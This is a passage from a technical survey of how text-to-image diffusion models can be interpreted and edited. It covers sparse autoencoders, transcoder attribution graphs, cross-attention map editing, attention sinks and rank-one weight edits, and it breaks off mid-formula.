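Surkov and colleagues looked for such directions in SDXL Turbo, the distilled model that can produce an image in one step. Its U-Net has 11 transformer blocks with cross-attention. Like Tinaz and colleagues, they recorded only the update that a block adds to its input. At one grid position, this is

Δ = (output of the block) − (input of the block),

a list of 1,280 numbers. Training on Δ instead of the output isolates what this block contributes. The sparse autoencoder then computes

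s = ReLU(TopK(W₁(Δ − b) + c)) and Δ̂ = W₂s + b.

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so at most k features are active at any position. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts both matrices and both bias vectors, b and c, to make the reconstruction Δ̂ close to Δ. A feature that never enters the top k would receive no correction and stay useless, so the loss has a second term:

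‖Δ − Δ̂‖² + (1/32) · ‖Δ − Δ̂ₐ‖²,

where Δ̂ₐ is a reconstruction from only the 256 strongest of these "dead" features.

The researchers ran the model on 1.5 million captions, which gave 384 million updates per block on a grid of 16 by 16 positions. They trained a separate autoencoder with 5,120 features for each block they studied and used it at every position. The training used no object labels. Early versions allowed 10 active features per position, and the best ones allowed 160.

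### Painting features into an image

Surkov and colleagues switched off the update of each of the 11 blocks in turn, looked at the resulting images for five prompts, and chose four blocks. To check how consistent each feature was, they then took ten of the images that activated it strongly and computed the average CLIP similarity between them. Random images scored 0.57, and images from the same prompt scored 0.89.

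| Block | Apparent role | Sparse features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 (first half of the U-Net) | Composition of the scene | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| mid.0 (bottleneck) | Unclear | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| up.0.0 (second half) | Local details | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| up.0.1 (second half) | Colour, texture and style | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Sparse features were more consistent than neurons on average in every block, but scores within each group vary with a standard deviation of 0.07 to 0.10, so many neurons scored higher than many features. The advantage was smallest at the bottleneck, where interventions also had the weakest effects. In the face models, the bottleneck was the best place to edit, but SDXL's bottleneck has the same grid size as the other three blocks, so it does not compress the image any further than they do.

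To edit an image, Surkov and colleagues draw a mask and add a feature's direction f to the update inside it:

Δ′ = Δ + A · f,

where A is a chosen strength inside the mask and zero outside. A negative strength removes the feature. In one example they painted a "tiger texture" feature over a pirate's face, and in another over every part of a cat except its ears.

This is the closest equivalent of insertion in a GAN, but it needs only a single direction, whereas Bau and colleagues set about 20 units to a fixed value. Features of the up.0.0 block add details only where the surroundings suit them, much as the church generator produced doors on buildings but not in the sky. Features of up.0.1 mostly change the painted region, while those of down.2.1 change the rest of the picture almost as much.

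Features learned from one-step images also worked in the four-step version of SDXL Turbo and in the ordinary SDXL model with 25 steps. In ordinary SDXL, adding the tiger texture in both guidance passes had no visible effect, even at double strength. As with ablation, guidance doesn't amplify a shift that is the same in both passes. Surkov and colleagues got the best results by adding the feature in the pass with the prompt and subtracting it in the other. If this shifts the two noise estimates by δ and −δ, the guided estimate moves by (1 + 2w)δ, or 9δ at w = 4.

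For a quantitative test, they generated pairs of images from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, such as one with a pig and one with a bunny. A segmentation model marked the animal in both. They ranked the features by how much larger their share of the activation was in the pig than in the bunny, then added the top features to the bunny image and subtracted the bottom ones. They measured how closely the result matched the new prompt and how much it differed from the original image, over 296 pairs in nine categories of edit. Sparse features gave a better trade-off between the two than neurons in every category except deleting an object, where the object often moved elsewhere.

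Surkov and colleagues also tried a method without a dictionary, which adds the block's whole update for the pig and subtracts the one for the bunny. They call it "highly effective", although features beat it in the same eight categories. As they transferred more features, the results approached those of the whole update. A dictionary is thus mainly useful for making smaller edits, such as transferring only part of what distinguishes the two animals.

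### Dictionaries that cover many steps

A dictionary learned from one-step images doesn't show how to handle features when activations change from step to step. Tinaz and colleagues avoid this problem by training a separate dictionary for each step. SAeUron, a concept-erasure method, trains a single dictionary on one block's activations pooled over all steps. According to *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026), TIDE scales and shifts the autoencoder's input by amounts that depend on the step, so that one dictionary can adapt to the changing activations of a diffusion transformer.

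Even with such adjustments, the dictionary describes each step on its own. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, wanted each feature to span the whole denoising process and to show when something new appears. They recorded the bottleneck's cross-attention update in Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points of a 50-step run. Neighbouring activations were so similar that a linear formula predicted two thirds of the variance of each from the one before. The researchers therefore kept the first activation a₀ and replaced each later one by what the formula failed to predict:

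rᵢ = aᵢ − (Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ).

Suppose one activation takes the values 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4, and the best prediction of each value is the one before it. The residuals are then 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0. An autoencoder trained on the original values has to reproduce the 4 at four points, while one trained on the residuals has to reproduce it only where it first appears. No information is lost, because the same formula turns the residuals back into activations.

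To test this, Yeung and colleagues changed the prompt at one of four known steps and trained a classifier to recover the step from the change in the features. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time. The table compares four designs with roughly the same number of active features:

| | Residuals, all steps together | Activations, all steps together | Residuals, one dictionary per step | Activations, one shared dictionary |
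|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained in the activations | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Variance explained in the residuals | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy from all features | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy from five features | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

Separate dictionaries were the most accurate, largely because each of their features belongs to one step, so the timing can be inferred from which features changed. Joint training on residuals came close when the classifier was given only five features, and it also lets researchers follow one feature through the whole process. On a diffusion transformer, it scored 0.62 with five features, compared with 0.54 for a TIDE-style dictionary and 0.33 for guessing. Part of the timing information was just the size of the change, and once Yeung and colleagues removed that, the two designs scored equally well.

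*SharedSAE* uses one dictionary across both steps and blocks, covering the same four blocks as Surkov and colleagues but in ordinary SDXL and over all 50 steps. Lei and Yao first divide each block's update by its typical size, then apply a small correction specific to that block and add terms that depend on the step. A shared encoder selects 20 of 10,240 features. During training, a penalty keeps the average feature activations of the other blocks close to those of the bottleneck. Without the block-specific correction, many directions became redundant, and a measure of how many independent directions the dictionary spans fell from 433 to 187. With a shared dictionary, researchers can track a concept's activity from one block to another during generation.

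### How well the dictionaries reconstruct and erase

Lei and Yao report that *SharedSAE* leaves 40.0 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 49.2 percent for four separate autoencoders of the kind Surkov and colleagues trained. It has 28.1 million parameters instead of 104.9 million. But the separate autoencoders were tested on one-step generation without guidance and the shared one on 50 steps, so they reconstructed different activations, and the comparison doesn't show which design reconstructs best. The figures of Yeung and colleagues don't show this either, because they come from another model and layer.

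To erase a concept, Lei and Yao compare prompts with and without it and select the ten features in each block whose share of the activation rises most. They leave out features that are active more than 90 percent of the time, then subtract the selected ones during generation. On 142 prompts that tend to produce nudity, this reduced the number of images a detector flagged from 59 to 1. The best of five competing methods left 16. However, 57 of the detector's 96 detections in the unedited images were of bellies and armpits, which are harmless. The count also doesn't measure how much the rest of each image changed.

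Their example images of other concepts show some side effects. Erasing a horse sometimes put a person in its place, and erasing a green truck left green in the background. One feature responded to cats, dogs and horses, so suppressing it can affect all three. Styles were harder to remove than objects, even with 50 features per block, because properties such as neon lighting are spread over the whole scene.

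Yeung and colleagues tested steering instead of erasure and found that most differences between their designs were within the margin of error.

Running an autoencoder during generation also takes time, and anyone with the model's files can remove it. Xiahou and colleagues measured 73.3 percent more time per image for SAeUron on SDXL Turbo. They therefore use the autoencoder only to prepare training data. They suppress the concept's features in one block's output, then fine-tune that block to produce the corrected output by itself. The finished model contains no autoencoder, so the erasure is again stored in ordinary weights. On one-step SDXL Turbo, this method's share of successful erasures was on average 36 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method.

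### Tracing a feature to its sources

A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one place in the network. It doesn't show how features in one layer produce those in a later one, because the feed-forward layers between them are nonlinear. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) addresses this with transcoders, which came from research on language models. A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder but predicts a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input.

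Mazur and colleagues applied transcoders to FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion transformer that needs only four denoising steps. Its first 19 blocks process words and image patches in separate streams, which exchange information through joint attention, and another 38 blocks process them together. They used 32 transcoders, one for each stream in the first 16 blocks, and adjusted the transcoders' inputs according to the denoising step, as TIDE does. Without that adjustment, the transcoders for the text stream had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. At the same sparsity, transcoders reconstructed the outputs as well as sparse autoencoders or slightly better.

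The tracing starts from one prompt, one denoising step and one target feature at one position:

1. Run the model and record all its activations.
2. Replace each feed-forward layer by its transcoder, and add the transcoder's error on this input as a constant.
3. Fix the attention weights and the scale factors of the normalisation layers at their recorded values.
4. Keep the same set of features active.

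These changes leave the output for this input exactly as it was. But everything before the target feature is now linear apart from constants, so its value h before the ReLU splits into a sum of contributions:

h − b = Σ A, with A = z · ⟨g ⊙ γ, f⟩.

Here b collects the constants, z is the activation of an earlier feature and f is its direction. The vector γ holds the fixed factors by which the model scales that layer's output, and g is the gradient of h at the input of the next block. A source with activation 3 and a weight of −0.5 contributes −1.5, which lowers the target. The recorded errors and the original inputs contribute similarly. One backward pass gives every direct contribution to the target, and repeating the calculation for the most influential sources builds a graph. Mazur and colleagues allow up to 1,000 passes, which take about 40 minutes on one H100 processor.

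The sum is exact, but it explains only one feature at one position and one step, not a whole image. Because the attention weights are fixed, it shows what information an image position receives from a word but not why the position attends to that word. After the researchers prune the graph to a readable size, earlier features account for 46 percent of an image feature's value and errors for 30 percent. Earlier features account for 84 percent of a text feature's value. The graph also leaves out the later blocks that turn the feature into pixels.

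### Testing the graphs on images

Mazur and colleagues tested their graphs by scaling feature activations, usually at all positions and steps, and generating the image again with the whole model. In ten of these experiments, people compared the new images with the originals without knowing which features had been changed.

One graph concerned a baseball bat. Some text features responded to the words "baseball bat", and others only to related words such as "glove" and "batter". Reversing the related features left a plain wooden stick or similar shape in 87.5 percent of images. Reversing the features for the bat itself did so in only 27.1 percent, and more often replaced or removed the object. A search for features active on the word "bat" would have missed the related ones.

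Another graph contained a text feature that was active on "dog" and had negative connections to cat features. Reversing this feature alone never turned a dog into a cat, suppressing the dog features alone did so in 1 of 36 images, and doing both did so in 13 of 36. This supports the graph, but the combined experiment also suppressed the dog features less strongly, which may have left more of an animal for the model to turn into a cat.

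The most thorough test concerned colours. Asked for a white stop sign, FLUX.1 usually draws a red one. Mazur and colleagues reversed a feature for red together with three others, and compared ways of choosing those three over eight prompts with 30 images each. The table gives percentages:

| Features changed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 62.9 | 0.8 |
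| Red feature only | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| Plus the three most active on the prompt | 64.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Plus the three that differ most from a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 0.8 | 75.8 |
| Plus the three most often active together with it | 76.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| Plus three from the graph | 82.1 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

The graph produced the right colour more often than features that are often active together, but the difference was not statistically significant. It also destroyed fewer objects, and 30 of the roughly 33 it did destroy came from a single prompt, for a blue strawberry. On two other models, FLUX.1[dev] and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the graph's lead in producing the right colour was clearer, at 81.9 to 62.7 percent and 65.7 to 41.4 percent respectively, though a vision-language model judged those images.

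Ordinary ablation corresponds to α = 0. Every intervention in the table used α = −80, which reverses a feature's contribution and makes it 80 times as large. This shows that the features can control the colour, but it is weaker evidence that the model depends on them at their normal strength. Mazur and colleagues also selected the examples, looking at about 2,000 features and building about 150 graphs to find cases worth testing.

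### Errors, stability and simpler alternatives

The part of an activation that a dictionary fails to reconstruct may matter. Surkov and colleagues edit the original update directly instead of replacing it with the reconstruction, so their edits do not add this error. Mazur and colleagues keep the error as a separate term. Neither approach shows what the missing part represents.

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without learning a useful dictionary. *D-Scope* compared 150 sparse autoencoders for two diffusion transformers, and one of them explained 99.97 percent of the variance while using only 1.5 percent of its features. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in FLUX.1, where a few directions contain most of the variance. Rescaling the activations so that every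 direction had equal variance reduced the share of dead features from more than 99 percent to less than 30 percent.

If a feature is a real part of the model's computation, two autoencoders with different random starting weights should both find it. There is little evidence on whether this happens for diffusion models. Surkov and colleagues cite only preliminary results, from work on language models, that separate training runs on similar data lead to largely the same features. Yeung and colleagues trained only one autoencoder per design. With 15,360 features instead of 3,840, their residual method's accuracy at timing a prompt change fell from 0.45 to 0.35. At the larger size, the method had no clear advantage over training on the activations themselves, although it still did better when the classifier used only five features.

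Simpler methods also do well. *D-Scope* looks up a feature by text, such as "red dress", by comparing the text with the image patches that activate each feature most. It then adds that feature to the dress, choosing the best strength for each image. Its strongest dictionary of sparse features achieved 86 percent of the improvement from a dense direction, which is the difference between the activations for the original and the desired image. The dense direction also changed the surroundings less on one model, SANA-Sprint, than any feature chosen by *D-Scope*'s better search method. But the sparse feature has a practical advantage, because the dense direction requires generating the desired image first.

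Shabalin and colleagues tested a dictionary that needs no gradient training, because its directions are stored activations from real examples. It reconstructed activations better than sparse autoencoders of similar size and scored about as well on their automatic interpretability test. However, the researchers noticed that the stored activations mostly captured colours and textures, while sparse features more often captured objects such as hats and faces, a difference the automatic test did not detect.

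In the same test, one vision-language model described what activated a feature, then judged which images fitted the description. Feed-forward neurons generally scored lower than sparse features, but several scored extremely high. These neurons responded to connected areas of the image with a fixed meaning, and Shabalin and colleagues think they probably influence the result. Researchers have recently argued that raw neurons in language models are more readable than previously assumed, but those neurons do not have to work at many noise levels. Shabalin and colleagues examined FLUX.1 only at the first step, on pure noise, so their test can't show whether its readable neurons keep the same meaning as the image becomes clearer.

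## How do cross-attention maps link words to regions, and how are they edited?

Each cross-attention map belongs to one word of the prompt, so researchers don't need a segmentation network or a vision-language model to label it, as they do for neurons and sparse features. They use these maps to find where a word affects the image and to edit the image.

### How a word gets its map

At every image position, a cross-attention layer gives each word a score, and the softmax turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into weights. Word j receives

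exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ).

Suppose the prompt is "dog on grass". At three positions in the image, the scores and weights might be:

| Position | Scores for "dog", "on", "grass" | Weight of "dog" | Weight of "on" | Weight of "grass" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 2, 0, 1 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Dog's paws | 2, 0, 2 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| Lawn | 0, 1, 2 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

Each row gives the weights that mix the value vectors for one image position. The column for "dog", laid out over the image, is that word's map. "Dog" scores 2 at both the head and the paws, but its weight is lower at the paws because "grass" also scores 2 there. A word's map therefore depends on the other words in the prompt.

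Each cross-attention head computes a separate map for each word at every step. Stable Diffusion v1 has 128 of these heads, so 50 steps produce 6,400 maps per word, not counting the guidance pass that has no prompt.

### Averaging the maps into one

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, combined all these maps into a single heat map per word. They enlarged each map to the size of the image and added up the maps from all heads, layers and steps. If D(x, y) is the sum at one pixel, the word's region consists of the pixels where

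D(x, y) ≥ τ · max D,

with a threshold τ between 0 and 1. For a test, they generated 100 images with Stable Diffusion 2.0 from captions in COCO, a large collection of photographs, and had annotators outline the objects by hand. At τ = 0.4, the regions for common object classes had a mean IoU of 64.8 percent. A mask covering the whole image scored 20.4 percent, so the maps clearly locate objects. The best segmentation network trained on those classes reached 84.0 percent. Restricting the sum to some of the steps or layers made the regions less accurate.

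Adjectives often had larger maps than the nouns they described. For the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the map of "rusty" extended far beyond the shovel, and the shed did not look clean. Tang and colleagues then kept all the maps fixed and replaced only "rusty". The shed turned wooden when the new word was "wooden" and grey when it was "metallic". This is better evidence than overlap because it shows that the word changes the places its map covers, but it comes from only a few example prompts.

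Adding up the maps from all the heads hides differences between them. Park, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, ranked the heads of Stable Diffusion v1.4 by how often they responded more to animal words than to words from 33 other categories. On 100 pictures of animals, the mean IoU was 77.7 percent for the average map of the top 30 heads, 75.4 percent for all heads and 61.7 percent for the bottom 30. The gain over using all heads is small, and Park and colleagues chose the number 30 using the same pictures. With 20 heads, the best score was 74.4 percent, slightly worse than with all heads.

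One of their examples shows more clearly why heads matter. The model drew both a live mouse and a computer mouse for the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk". The map for "mouse" from the heads most relevant to animals covered only the animal, and the map from the heads most relevant to electronics covered only the device. The average over all heads covered both.

### Sharper maps from output vectors

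MMDiT transformers have no separate cross-attention, but their joint attention still contains weights between words and image patches. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) gets more accurate maps from one such model, FLUX.1[schnell], by adding tokens for concepts such as "dog" or "sky", which need not appear in the prompt. These tokens pass through the same layers as the prompt, using the same parameters. They attend to the image patches and to each other, but the patches and the prompt do not attend to them, so the image stays the same.

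In each layer, every patch and every concept receives an output vector, the weighted average of the value vectors it has read. If oₓ is the output vector of a patch and o꜀ that of a concept, the concept's map is

softmax(oₓ · o꜀),

where the softmax runs over the concepts. Helbling and colleagues average this over the last ten of the layers that process words and patches in separate streams. Ordinary attention maps compare queries with keys instead, before the layer has gathered any information.

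They tested the maps on real photographs, after adding a medium amount of noise. ImageNet-Segmentation contains 4,276 photographs, mostly of one central object, and Pascal VOC is another standard collection. The table gives the mean IoU in percent:

| Maps | Model | ImageNet-Segmentation | Pascal VOC, one class per image | Pascal VOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | FLUX.1 | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |
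| Ordinary attention maps | FLUX.1 | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| Heat maps of Tang and colleagues | SDXL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| Self-attention maps | DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels | 69.4 | 64.3 | not tested |

The comparison within FLUX.1 is the most informative because it uses the same model throughout. Comparing value vectors instead of output vectors gave a score of only 29.7 percent on ImageNet-Segmentation. The score fell to 34.9 percent when the concept tokens could not attend to the image patches, so a concept's vector seems to become useful only after it has incorporated information from the image. In the one-class tests, Helbling and colleagues supplied the correct class name and thresholded every map at its mean. Other thresholds might have suited the competing methods better.

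The concept tokens' maps show which patches the model represents similarly to "dog". The token for "dog" can't have caused those patches to look like a dog, because concept tokens are designed not to affect the image.

### Editing an image by replaying its maps

Changing one word of a prompt usually changes the whole picture, even with the same starting noise. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, avoided this in Imagen, a text-to-image model from Google. They generate two images in parallel from the same noise, one with the original prompt and one with the edited prompt. At each step they overwrite the maps of the second run with those of the first, separately for every head, but keep the value vectors of the edited prompt. If "cat" replaces "dog" in the earlier example, the position at the animal's head receives

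0.67 · v(cat) + 0.09 · v(on) + 0.24 · v(grass),

where v is a word's value vector. The information about the cat thus goes to the places that received the information about the dog. In one of the paper's examples, a lemon cake became a pumpkin cake of the same shape, and the lemons beside it turned into pumpkins.

The method can also add words to a prompt. To turn "a castle next to a river" into a "children drawing of a castle next to a river", Hertz and colleagues reuse the original maps for the words that both prompts share and use new maps for the added words. A third kind of edit strengthens or weakens the effect of one word, such as "fluffy" in "a fluffy red ball", by multiplying its map by a number between −2 and 2. The multiplication happens after the softmax, so the weights no longer add up to 1. Doubling a weight of 0.67 gives 1.34, and the image position receives more of that word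 without receiving less of the others.

All three edits leave the network's weights unchanged and affect only the image being generated, unlike changes to the matrices that compute keys and values. None of the three can move an object to another part of the picture.

### Keeping the maps for too long

Hertz and colleagues replay the maps only for a chosen share of the steps, starting with the earliest. When they replayed none, the new picture had little in common with the old one. With a bicycle's maps replayed at every step, a prompt for a car still produced a bicycle. The early maps determine the composition, so stopping the replay partway preserves the layout but lets the object's shape change. The best share of steps depends on how much the shape has to change.

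In *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) investigated why some replays fail. They trained small classifiers to identify a word from its map alone, choosing among ten animals or ten colours. Averaged over the layers shown, accuracy was 93 to 98 percent for five animals and 76 to 93 percent for five colours. The classifiers could have recognised an animal by its outline, but a colour has no outline, so a map must carry more than the object's shape. The map of "car" in prompts such as "an orange car" sometimes revealed the colour too, because the text encoder mixes information between neighbouring words.

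This doesn't prove that a replayed map preserves the old colour, because the value vectors come from the new prompt. The editing examples are more direct evidence. When the maps were replaced in every layer, a dog did not fully become a rabbit and a black car did not become coral. This may be because the map also sets how much of a word each position receives, and the amount that suited "black" may be too small for "coral".

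Liu and colleagues therefore replay the self-attention maps, which record how image positions relate to each other, instead of the cross-attention maps. Replaying them in all layers also blocked the edit, but replaying them only in layers 4 to 14 kept the layout and let the object change.

### Guiding the maps instead of replacing them

Parmar, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Image-to-Image Translation*, proposed a gentler method, called pix2pix-zero. It first regenerates the original image and saves its maps, M_ref. For the edit, it adds a direction to the prompt's embedding, such as the average difference between many sentences about dogs and many about cats. At each step it computes the new maps M_edit and measures their distance from the old ones,

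L = ‖M_edit − M_ref‖.

It then shifts the noisy image x slightly to x − λ · ∂L/∂x, where λ sets the strength of the guidance, and runs the denoiser on the result. The network still computes its own maps, but the shifted image makes them more like the old ones.

Parmar and colleagues tested this on real photographs and sketches with Stable Diffusion v1.4. In the table, the first number is the percentage of edits that succeeded, meaning that CLIP found the result closer to the target text than to the original one. The number in brackets measures how far the structure moved from the original, so lower is better:

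| Edit | Word swap, maps free | Word swap, maps replayed (Prompt-to-Prompt) | Sentence direction, maps free | Sentence direction, maps guided (pix2pix-zero) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat to dog | 72.0 (0.087) | 66.0 (0.080) | 100.0 (0.095) | 92.4 (0.044) |
| Horse to zebra | 94.0 (0.123) | 18.4 (0.095) | 97.6 (0.130) | 75.2 (0.066) |
| Add glasses to a cat | 37.6 (0.085) | 69.6 (0.081) | 20.8 (0.103) | 71.2 (0.028) |
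| Sketch to oil pastel | 32.4 (0.082) | 10.8 (0.079) | 88.4 (0.087) | 75.2 (0.052) |

Guidance roughly halved the change in structure for most edits but lowered their success rate, though it raised the success rate for adding glasses. Prompt-to-Prompt did much worse than pix2pix-zero at turning horses into zebras, which requires adding stripes. Part of pix2pix-zero's lead comes from the sentence direction, which alone raised success from about 72 to 100 percent for cats and dogs. Prompt-to-Prompt was also designed mainly for generated images, and its results on photographs depend on how well the model can reconstruct them.

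### Replaying maps in transformers

Joint attention makes replaying more complicated because one large map also contains the weights between words. Copying the whole map applies the old prompt's word-to-word weights to the new prompt's value vectors, which can distort the result. In *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing*, Shin, Hwang and colleagues (2025) therefore copy only the queries and keys of the image patches and leave those of the words unchanged. Doing this for the first 20 percent of the steps usually worked well in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1.

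When FLUX.1[schnell] generates an image in four steps, copying into every layer during even one step could make the result almost identical to the original, so Shin and colleagues copied into only the first 38 of its 57 layers. They also found that the word maps of larger transformers are well placed but noisy. To restrict an edit to one region, they chose the five layers whose maps best matched the output of a segmentation model on 100 other prompts, and smoothed the maps from those layers.

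### Placing an object with a word or with units

Replaying a map resembles inserting units in a GAN, since both determine where an object appears. Bau and colleagues added a door to a church by setting 20 units to high values at chosen positions. If the door appears, those units are sufficient to produce it in that setting. In Prompt-to-Prompt, the value vector of "door" would supply the content, and the map would determine where it goes. Such an edit would show that the word and its maps together can produce a door at that place, but it wouldn't identify the neurons or later layers that turn the value vector into a door.

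Replaying is also less selective because it usually copies the maps of all heads and layers at once, so we can't tell from a successful edit which of them matter. And each map is named after an input word, which may not match a single concept inside the network, as with "mouse", which names two different objects.

### Strong attention with little effect on the meaning

A large weight in a map doesn't guarantee a large effect, because the layer multiplies each word's weight by that word's value vector. For example, a word with weight 0.5 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.05, while a word with weight 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 contributes one four times as long. Later layers may also discard or offset what a word contributes.

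Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, tested this by removing the tokens that receive the most attention, known as attention sinks. For each head and step in Stable Diffusion 3, they averaged the attention that every token receives over all queries,

mⱼ = (1/N) · Σ Aᵢⱼ,

where Aᵢⱼ is the weight that query i gives to token j and N is the number of queries. In layer 12, the top token received about 9.5 percent of all attention. They subtracted 10,000 from its score before the softmax, which reduces its weight to practically zero and shares that weight among the other tokens. Each image had a counterpart generated from the same noise without the intervention.

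Over 553 prompts, the average CLIP similarity between image and prompt fell by 0.0005 from a typical value of about 0.33, and the 95 percent confidence interval included zero. Removing the top token in three layers at once raised it by 0.0009, and removing the top five tokens in layer 12 raised it by 0.0011. An experiment on cross-attention at SDXL's bottleneck also found no clear change.

The images did change, however. When Wu and Summa removed the same top token from all heads of layer 12, the LPIPS distance to the original image was 0.35, compared with 0.05 for a random token. The sinks therefore affect how the picture looks, even though it still matches the prompt about equally well. With ten or more tokens removed, the images also scored lower on a model trained on human preferences than after random removals, while the CLIP similarity stayed the same.

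CLIP similarity is a coarse measure that can miss a wrong count or a misplaced object. The test also removed tokens from at most three layers, so the prompt could still affect the image through the other layers. Almost all the sinks were text tokens, but Wu and Summa did not determine whether these were meaningful words or the padding that fills up short prompts. If they were mostly padding, removing them would not show how much the image depends on the attention map for a word like "dog".

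## How can a rule stored in the weights be rewritten?

Replaying attention maps changes one image at a time. To change what a model generates for a concept in every later image, researchers edit its weights. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced this kind of rule editing for GANs, and the methods for diffusion models use nearly the same mathematics.

### A layer as a memory

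Any matrix W can work as a memory. To store a value v under a key k, where k is a vector of length 1, you add the matrix vkᵀ to W. Multiplying the new part by k then returns v, because kᵀk = 1. One matrix can hold several such pairs without error if their keys are at right angles to each other. Otherwise the pairs interfere, and the best W is the one with the smallest total error,

Σ ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖².

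Bau and colleagues treated a convolutional layer of a trained generator as a memory of this kind. In their example, a key is the 512 activations at one grid position, and its value is the 2,304 numbers the layer outputs around that position (3 by 3 positions with 256 channels each). Positions with similar keys tend to show similar things in different images, such as the tops of towers. Changing the value the layer returns for the tower-top key should therefore change the tops of towers in all the images the generator produces.

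Suppose the key k* should return a new value v*. The new matrix must satisfy Wk* = v* exactly and otherwise keep the total error over all the old pairs as small as possible. If the columns of K are the old keys and C = KKᵀ, the solution of this constrained least-squares problem is

W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − W₀k*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

The change is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ · (k*ᵀC⁻¹k). The factor C⁻¹ reduces the influence of activations that are large for most keys, so the edit depends mostly on what distinguishes k* from other keys. For example, suppose k* = (1, 1) and C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the first activation is large for most keys. The output for the key (1, 0) then changes by about 1 percent as much as the output for k*, while the output for (0, 1) changes by about 99 percent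 as much.

A real layer also contains nonlinear operations, so the formula for Λ no longer holds exactly. Bau and colleagues kept the direction C⁻¹k* and found Λ by gradient descent.

### Turning domes into trees

In their interface, a user copies an object from one generated image, pastes it into another and marks a few similar places where the new rule should apply. Bau and colleagues used this to replace the domes on churches with either spires or trees in StyleGAN2, a later GAN than the one used for most of the dissection experiments. Over 10,000 images, a segmentation network measured the percentage of dome pixels that changed to the new class. LPIPS measured how much the rest of the picture changed:

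| Method | Spires: dome pixels changed | Spires: change elsewhere | Trees: dome pixels changed | Trees: change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit restricted to chosen directions | 92.0 | 0.02 | 48.7 | 0.03 |
| One layer, no restriction | 80.7 | 0.29 | 41.3 | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 41.2 | 0.36 | 10.2 | 0.31 |

The tree edit had rank one and the spire edit rank ten. Fewer than half of the pixels changed, but this is still a considerable result because trees on towers do not occur in the training photographs. Restricting the edits to low rank made them more accurate and reduced their side effects, probably because a few examples cannot determine millions of free weights.

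A rule edit can also be more precise than ablation. The church generator sometimes imitated stock-photo watermarks. Over 1,000 images, 64 were visible in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Zeroing the 30 units most closely associated with the watermark text removed all the watermarks in the middle but left six at the bottom. Zeroing 60 units left four and began to distort the churches. A rank-one edit, with one successful ablation result as its target, removed every watermark and changed little else.

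Bau and colleagues also altered a relationship between two objects. In a GAN that generates kitchens, adding a window makes shiny tabletops brighter. They took 15 scenes with and without bright windows and searched for a rank-one change to a single layer that would swap the bright and dim reflections. In the edited model, adding windows made the tables darker. The evidence is limited to example pictures, but it suggests that one direction in one layer can control how distant parts of a scene depend on each other.

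### The word as the key

The equivalent edit in a text-to-image diffusion model usually changes the cross-attention layers, where the text embedding of a word takes the place of the GAN's key. Attention has its own "keys" and "values", which are easy to confuse with the memory's. In the memory's terms, the text embedding c is the key for both of the layer's text matrices, W_K and W_V, and the two stored values are the attention key W_K c and the attention value W_V c.

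Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used this to change what a model assumes when a prompt leaves a detail unspecified. Their method, TIME, takes a source prompt such as "a pack of roses" and a destination prompt such as "a pack of blue roses". Let cᵢ be the embedding of a word in the source prompt and cᵢ* the embedding of the same word in the destination prompt. The word "blue" has no counterpart in the source prompt, so its own embedding is left out, but the text encoder has already mixed its meaning into the embedding of "roses".

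For each of the two matrices, the target output is vᵢ* = W₀cᵢ*, which is what the unedited layer returns for the destination prompt. TIME minimises

Σ ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + λ‖W − W₀‖²,

where the second term keeps the new matrix close to the old one. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

W(Σ cᵢcᵢᵀ + λI) = Σ vᵢ*cᵢᵀ + λW₀,

and therefore

W = (Σ vᵢ*cᵢᵀ + λW₀)(Σ cᵢcᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

This edit is closed-form, so the formula gives the new weights without any training. Orgad and colleagues applied it to all 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion v1.4, which took about 0.4 seconds and changed 2.2 percent of the diffusion model's parameters.

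With a single edited embedding c, the formula simplifies to

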